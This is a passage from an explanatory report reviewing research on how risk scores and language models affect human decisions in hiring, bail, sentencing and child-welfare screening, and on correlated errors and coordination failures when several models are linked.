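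The preliminary results only partly support the model. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women of the same age and education, participants who saw combined averages rated them about equally. Seeing separate averages for men and women raised participants' guesses for women, which widened the gap between otherwise similar people. The participants' main mistake therefore seems to have been misjudging how education and age relate to test scores in each group. Whether the gender information reduced disparity depends on which men and women one compares.

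### Do people take over a model's bias?

The official in the earlier example brought a bias to the system, but people can also acquire one from a model. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), volunteers diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI gave good advice on most pictures but was always wrong about those with 40 percent dark cells. These errors were all in the same direction and did not involve social groups. The volunteers then continued without the AI.

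In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the test and told some participants beforehand that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In the experiment shown here, the AI was always wrong about pictures with 60 percent dark cells.

| Errors on the pictures the AI got wrong | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
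| 2023: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 2026: AI in the first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026: AI in the first phase, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026: no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed, on pictures that others classified easily. They may have learned the AI's rule, or they may have needed time to start checking carefully again. The phase without the AI came straight after the phase with it, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts. Practice without the AI did not prevent people from making its mistakes once they used it. In another of the 2023 experiments, people who first worked alone made errors on 7 percent of these pictures, then on 37 percent once the AI began to advise them.

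The evidence that warnings help is mixed. In the 2026 experiment shown above, the warning hardly helped while the AI was giving advice. After the advice stopped, the warned group's error rate of 15 percent did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's 24 percent or from the 6 percent among people who never had AI. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the benefit was clearer, and the warning reduced errors during the AI phase from about 30 to 17 percent.

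Social bias can spread in a similar way. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants relied on gender stereotypes before they saw any AI output. Their choices then changed with the bias of the simulated AI, which could strengthen or reverse their original bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that repeated exchanges can make such a bias grow.

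*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated language models that favoured applicants of certain races. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people without AI chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates. The 90 percent figure does not show how much bias a real model would pass on, because it is a maximum and the researchers built the bias into the advice.

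People do not adopt everything an AI suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants found AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, yet their donations to charity did not differ from those of people who had no advice. A study may also find no influence because the AI had no bias to pass on. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) offers this explanation for an earlier German study, which found no gender bias in either an AI's writing suggestions or the students' texts.

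Bias can also arise from how applicants' and employers' tools interact. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference was independent of the candidates' quality. An employer that tested its model only on applications written by people could not detect it.

Several employers using similar models can create a further disparity, which *Monocultural Biases* (2026) calls unequal systemic exclusion. Suppose two employers each reject half of group A and half of group B. If their decisions about group A are independent, both employers reject 25 percent of its members. If both models reject the same people in group B, both employers reject 50 percent of its members. Each employer selects the two groups at the same rate, but members of group B are twice as likely to end up with no offer.

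### What component audits still find

Fairness tests of single components remain useful, partly because a company can often fix the components separately. In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021) studied systems that recommend items such as books by multiplying several models' scores. They first show how multiplying scores can go wrong. One model predicts whether a reader will click on a book, and another predicts how highly the reader will rate it. Each model ranks a book by a non-white author first, two by white authors next and another by a non-white author last. Multiplying the scores puts the two books by white authors on top, because each book by a non-white author gets the best score from one model and the worst from the other.

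They then tested how much this matters in practice. On several datasets, including one from a large working recommender system, making every component fair separately largely made the whole system fair, but fixing any single component was not enough. Their method also estimates how fair the system would become if one component were made fair, so a company can see which component to improve first. But these systems combine scores by a fixed formula, whereas an official may treat flags for two groups differently, so the result is less reassuring for systems that include people.

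Component tests can also reveal problems that don't show in the final decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the internal signals influencing language models' hiring decisions differed between demographic groups, even where the decisions did not directly show a difference.

An auditor can detect more bias by recording each component's ratio than by recording only whether it passed. In the hiring example, noting only that both stages met the four-fifths rule would miss the overall shortfall, but an auditor who recorded the two ratios of 85 percent could find it by multiplying them, without separately testing the whole system. However, the auditor must measure the second ratio inside the working pipeline, using people who passed the first stage.

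Testing only the whole system can also miss imbalances in its parts that cancel out. Suppose a score flags 20 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, and an official acts on 90 percent of A's flags and 60 percent of B's. The official investigates 18 percent of each group, so the system appears fair. If a new official then acts on 75 percent of all flags in both groups, the rates become 15 percent for group A and 22.5 percent for group B. A separate audit of the score could have found the imbalance before the first official left.

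## What happened when courts and child-welfare agencies gave decision-makers algorithmic scores?

Risk scores have so far done little to make court decisions more accurate or the public safer. Child-protection staff have had more success with them. In one county, staff corrected some of a score's mistakes. In a randomised trial in another county, children came to less harm when staff could see a score. Officials in both settings often overrode the scores, so the results depended on why and how well they did so.

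In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or has to deposit cash bail. Before some of these hearings, the judge receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The ratings are based on nine factors about age and criminal history, and don't use race or gender. A fixed formula combines the ratings with other considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

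Two counties could therefore give their judges the same predictions but different recommendations. The predictions are moderately good. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

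### Why nobody can simply count a judge's mistakes

A judge at a bail hearing can err by releasing someone who then offends or misses court, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have done neither. Court records show only the mistaken releases. Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 people, and 15 of those released offend or miss court. Anywhere from none to all of the other 25 might have done the same, so the judge could have been right in anywhere from 60 to 85 of the 100 cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because they see the correct answer for only some decisions.

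The judge may have held the 25 because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. They would then be more dangerous than their scores suggest. An evaluator who assumed that they would have behaved like released people with the same score would mistake a sensible decision for an error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a further difficulty in sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence. A harsh sentence therefore does not prove that the judge expected the person to reoffend.

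### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem with interim data from a trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's ratings and recommendation. The arrested people did not know which group they were in, so the PSA could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

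Because chance formed the groups, both should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge correctly releases more of these people in one group, fewer of them can be facing cash bail in that group. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows how this works:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 600 | 620 |
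| Signature bond, misconduct | 150 | 155 |
| Cash bail, correct answer unknown | 250 | 225 |

With the score, the judge correctly releases 20 more people, so 20 fewer face needless cash bail, but the judge also mistakenly releases 5 more. The score therefore prevents a net 15 mistakes, although nobody can tell how many mistakes the judge makes in total.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If a mistaken release costs 1 and a needless demand for cash bail costs ℓ, the score changes the total cost by:

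(change in mistaken releases) − ℓ × (change in correct releases) = 5 − 20ℓ

The score helps if needless bail is more than a quarter as bad as a mistaken release. Someone who considers a mistaken release ten times as bad as needless bail would prefer the judge to work without the score.

In the real trial, the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, whether Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. It did change some decisions:

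| Judge's decision compared with the PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation about 70 percent of the time without seeing it and 75.5 percent of the time when shown it. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points, and a court that recorded only the 75.5 percent could easily overestimate the PSA's influence.

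No defendant in the trial had a bail decision made by the PSA alone, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case. Cases where the judge and the PSA agreed don't affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. Where the judge granted a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, the records show how the defendant behaved after release. The outcome is uncertain only where the judge required cash bail and the PSA recommended release, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases that the judge decided without the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible results for such cases, then narrowed the range using records from the cases that the judge decided with the PSA.

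Even with this uncertainty, using the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail for more people than the judge's decisions did. The number of mistaken releases did not differ significantly. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were better as long as needless bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, they were better if needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as much, and below that the results were inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

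The same method can test any other rule for deciding these cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 12 characteristics of each arrested person and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, and it made more mistakes overall. But it had only those 12 characteristics, so a newer model with the full case file might do better.

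Another limit is that the interim data cover about 40 percent of the trial's cases. The analysis also scores each decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond, regardless of whether cash bail would change that. If someone would miss court either way, demanding cash bail counts as correct even though it doesn't get them to court.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the judge should see the PSA. For predicting new crimes, the best simple rule was to show it only when the ratings for missing court and for new crime were both fairly high and the PSA also included a warning of violence. This rule would have prevented only about one mistake per 100 cases.

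### Why most judges in another city did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) seems to contradict the Dane County trial. The study covers bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm for 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54 percent of those it recommended detaining, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

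Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. This kept lenient judges from looking less accurate just for being lenient. Some of the low-scoring defendants had been jailed, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. They estimated this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released, which was possible because cases were assigned to judges roughly at random.

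The judges' release decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, higher than the algorithm's would have. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The apparent contradiction may arise from where each study set the cutoff for release. Angelova and colleagues asked who was better at picking out the riskiest defendants when the judge and the algorithm released equally many. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as Dane County used them. These called for cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25 percent. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would offend if released:

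| | Released | Released and offend | Held needlessly | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 75 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| Algorithm with a strict cutoff | 64 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Algorithm with the judge's release rate | 75 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The algorithm in this example ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does, but it makes more mistakes because the court has set the cutoff too strictly. The court could fix this by moving the cutoff, without changing the predictions.

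The studies also differed in their algorithms and judges. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, who may have been unusually good. Angelova's study covered 62 judges, so its successful 10 percent were only about six people.

The more accurate judges were similar to their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The more accurate judges' advantage therefore seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

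Less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, with no detectable change in misconduct. The more accurate judges did not. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others put more emphasis on demographic factors, including race. Angelova and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive, but it points to skills that courts could teach judges.

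### Knowledge, other goals and prejudice

Decision-makers can also override a score to serve a goal that the score doesn't measure. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied criminal sentencing in Virginia, where the state had introduced a risk assessment partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Judges changed some sentences in response, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. The judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggested that they had goals besides preventing crime.

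Age is a likely example. Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges always following the recommendations and found that fewer people would have gone to prison but young people would have received longer sentences. Young people tend to reoffend more often, so their risk scores are high, but a judge may consider youth a reason for mercy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the simulated policy would also have slightly increased reoffending. That estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, an assumption that selective labels make doubtful.

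Prejudice may explain some of the departures. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whether a defendant was young, married or employed could affect whether a judge departed from the recommendation. Race could too, and Black defendants received longer sentences. They suggest that judges' bias against a group other than their own could explain this, although differences in case facts that the researchers could not see might also contribute.

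An auditor who has only the scores and the override rate may be unable to distinguish these reasons. Suppose a score labels 100 people high-risk in each of three courts, and the judge in each court releases 20 of them. One judge releases people who have just secured a place in drug treatment, another releases the youngest, and another releases only white defendants. An audit of the score's accuracy and its error rates for each group would give the same result in all three courts. To tell the judges apart, an auditor would need to know whom they released, what they knew and what happened afterwards. A legal requirement for human oversight does not determine which kind of override judges will make.

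### When a recommendation changes decisions without new information

Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges already received a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. Because the predictions stayed the same, Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendation by comparing these cases with high-risk cases and with the period before the change.

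The recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50 percent. If judges had used the tool only to learn about risk, the recommendations should have made no difference, because they contained no new prediction. Albright attributes the increase to leniency becoming less risky for the judge. If a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could point to the official recommendation to release.

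White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations. A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose one judge hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants and grants lenient bail to half of each group. Another hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants and grants it to 30 percent of each. Overall, 46 percent of white defendants and 34 percent of Black defendants receive lenient bail.

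Differences between judges may not be the whole explanation. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that a 2019 version of Albright's study also found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. An auditor would therefore need to compare defendants with the same score and the same judge, in addition to examining the state's overall rates.

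Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Green and Chen's 2019 online experiment, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected predictions for high-risk Black and white defendants differently. Fogliato and colleagues cite Green and Chen's 2021 research as evidence that a tool can change the criteria people use to decide.

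Someone could believe that a defendant has a 20 percent chance of offending both before and after seeing a score, yet give that risk more weight once it appears as a number. No similar number appears for the job or home that the defendant could lose by being jailed. A study that tested only whether people's predictions became more accurate would not detect this shift in weight. Online participants do not face the consequences of their decisions, so the effect on judges could be larger or smaller.

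In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with risk assessment and the odds of reoffending were 15 percent lower. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial, the first randomised trial of its kind in real courts, found no improvement. The reviewers searched selectively instead of collecting every study, and nearly all the good evidence comes from a few tools in the United States.

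Simulations have predicted much larger benefits. In one by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Those reductions depend on judges following the algorithm, which they often don't do.

### Child-welfare staff and the Allegheny score

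In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. The version in these studies used two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The tool showed the higher of the two scores. A call worker gathered information, made a recommendation and then ran the tool, and a supervisor made the final decision.

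In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with what the tool alone would have done. For the tool alone, they counted every score of 15 or higher as a decision to investigate. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families faced investigation was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff using it.

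The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated their calculations in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
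| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff using the tool investigated a larger share of cases involving Black children than of other cases, and the gap was about the same as before the tool arrived. Following the tool alone would have produced a larger gap, which staff prevented. It would also have meant investigating more families, which could account for some of the difference. Fogliato and colleagues ruled this out by holding the total number of investigations constant. Following the tool alone would then have meant investigating 66 percent of cases involving Black children and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 points. Staff using the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points.

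A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because one group of children may face more danger or need more help. Accuracy doesn't resolve the question either, because correcting the data reversed the original result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff using the tool were right for 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

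The measure of accuracy is also questionable because it counts a later report or a foster placement as the correct answer, and a placement partly depends on the county's own decision to investigate. Staff often had concerns other than these outcomes when they decided. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant. That override might reflect better knowledge of the family or a different view of what justifies an investigation.

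A technical fault provided better evidence that staff could recognise the tool's mistakes. For some time, the tool misread certain records and showed the wrong scores. Fogliato and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. When the tool showed too low a score, staff investigated more often than in cases with the same correct score where the tool had shown it accurately. The county was also more likely to accept these families for services or reopen an earlier case, which suggests that the staff were right to be concerned.

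Staff could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, so they had a chance to notice what the tool had missed. However, the fault did not affect cases at random, and most of the errors were small. There were also signs that staff relied too much on the tool. If the foster-care score was 18 or higher, the county required a supervisor's approval not to investigate the family. The tool triggered this requirement by mistake in 41 cases, and staff investigated those families more often, though there were too few cases to be sure that the mistake was the cause.

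How staff respond may also depend on how extreme the score is. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. An average override rate would not show that difference.

### A trial that measured harm to children

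From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care.

The trial avoided much of the selective labels problem because its main outcome came from statewide hospital records, which covered families whether or not anyone had investigated them. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into one index of harm. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, though the evidence for this result was weaker (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance,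 but not how to combine them.

When the teams could see the score, they did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than when teams had no score, and investigators found more injuries among those they did investigate. The score summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team knew. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from having to piece together the family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

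They also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, because that was neither legal nor practical, so this comparison rests on more assumptions than the estimated reduction in harm does.

In Colorado, the score reduced a racial disparity in the teams' decisions, whereas in Allegheny County staff had kept the tool from widening one. Without the score, the Colorado teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children at the same level of risk. With it, they investigated both at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of these comparisons included as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. For Hispanic and low-income children, Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams avoided extra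 investigations that the score alone would have caused.

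## What errors appear when several models and people are linked?

A bail judge and the risk score they consult form a short chain, but organisations also build longer ones. One language model might write a computer program, a second might check it, and a person might approve the result. Such systems can make errors that testing each component separately does not reveal. Better models make some of these errors rarer, but others persist until someone changes how the components are linked.

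Researchers often call such errors emergent, a word with a modest sense and a strong one. In the modest sense, a property is emergent if the joined system has it but tests of each component alone do not show it. For example, the separate scores of a doctor and a model do not show how many errors they share.

A property is emergent in the strong sense if nobody could derive it even with full knowledge of the parts and their links. The evidence on linked models does not require such properties, and some of it points the other way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of models that estimated probabilities. In one team, mutual criticism silenced a minority that was right. In another, later models gave a confident probability without checking the evidence that earlier ones had passed on. The paper concludes that it appears feasible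 to predict a team's likely type of failure from its design alone.

### Models that make the same mistakes

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often, using the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
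|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Shared training is one possible reason. Another is that some wrong answers are nearly right, and accurate models may be more likely to pick those.

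Developers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive, but errors the two models share can inflate the score. Suppose a judge model grades another model on 100 questions by comparing its answers with the judge's own. Both are right on 65 questions, only the judge on 15, only the other model on 5, and neither on 15. The other model's true score is 70. The judge wrongly rejects the 5 answers that only the other model got right, but accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. If the two give the same wrong answer on 5 of the 15 questions they both miss, the mistakes cancel out and the judge's score is 70. If they match on 9, it is 74. In the Helm data, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

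A panel of judges helps little if they share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence related to another, for instance whether it followed from it or contradicted it. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items and the best single model on 71.8 percent. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. Kohli estimates how many independent votes the panel was worth as:

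k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With the same φ, even an infinitely large panel would be worth only 2.6 votes. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

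Comparing models two at a time can still miss how often all of them fail. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions and follow the majority:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the first case | None | A, B | A, C | B, C | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong in the second case | A, B, C | A | B | C | 3 of 4 |

In both cases, each model is wrong twice and each pair of models is wrong together once. Yet the majority is right three times as often in the second case, even though no rule for choosing among the models' answers could get the first question right in that case.

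Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail together. In Chen's test of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), about 2.5 times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

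Pairing models from different developers also helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models from five families judge the same claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9 percent) than for pairs from the same family (9.8 percent). With another type of classifier, it was higher for pairs from different families (8.9 percent, compared with 8.4 percent). How often each model was wrong mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

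An evaluator can detect some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, the evaluator can ask two models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The method misses the error if both models say that 61 is larger and not smaller, because those answers are consistent.

Shared errors can do harm even when the models never communicate. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

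As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a checker may catch a smaller fraction of them. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 claims wrong and share 10 of those errors. Comparing their answers exposes half of each model's errors. If both improve to 5 errors but share 4, the number of missed errors falls from 10 to 4, but the comparison exposes only one in five of each model's errors. Engineers have long faced the same problem with safeguards that fail together from a common cause.

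### Agents that fail to coordinate

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching the web or running code. When several agents share a task, they can also fail because of how they divide the work and what they tell one another. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 records of such teams at work, from seven software frameworks. The teams failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks, depending on the system. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories:

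| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent ignores another's input, or guesses instead of asking |
| Verification | 24% | An agent approves a wrong result, or stops too early |

These shares do not measure how many failures came from linking the agents. An agent that disobeys instructions might do so even when working alone, and testing it alone could reveal this. The finding that redesigning a team could improve its results with the same model is better evidence that the links contribute to failures. The shares may also reflect mistakes by the language model that labelled the records.

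Other kinds of systems fail in different ways. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that software developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63 percent did not fit any of the 14 types. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of the 14 types, such as a lost conversation history, do not occur there because they require a shared process. Others become more serious, such as when one agent relies on another's unchecked confirmation.

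Adding agents can spread errors or contain them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements across six sets of tasks and nine models, 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% |
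| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents who also message one another | 45.2% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 63.1 percent and single agents 34.9 percent. The team's agents could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, independent teams scored 17.0 percent and single agents 56.8 percent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to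 check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. On whole tasks, the error rate rose from 53.4 percent with one agent to 63.0 percent with independent agents, which is 1.18 times as high. A coordinator reduced some kinds of error. Agents in centralised teams lost track of earlier information at a rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents. Hybrid teams introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages, at a rate of 12.4 percent.

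Better models should prevent many failures of individual agents. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash had consistently fewer failures than the other two models tested. But better models also leave less room for a team to improve on a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This was their most robust result, though it assumes a fixed total amount of computation, so each agent in a larger team gets less. Their strongest models, such as GPT-5, were also more than a year old by the end of 2026.

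More capable agents may also be worse at correcting one another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. The paper attributes this to better models writing more persuasive arguments, which makes other models more likely to defer to them. If so, a company that upgrades every agent in a team may need to change the order in which they speak, or have each agent answer before seeing the others' answers.

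### Bias that develops through interaction

A group of models can develop a preference that its members did not have at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had copies of the same model play a naming game in groups of 24. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, such as Q or M. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

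The groups nearly always settled on one letter. Since the letters were equally useful, each should have won about half the time, but with all four models tested, one letter won more often. The agents' first choices showed no such preference. With Llama 3.1, agents picked M as their first choice 50.8 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

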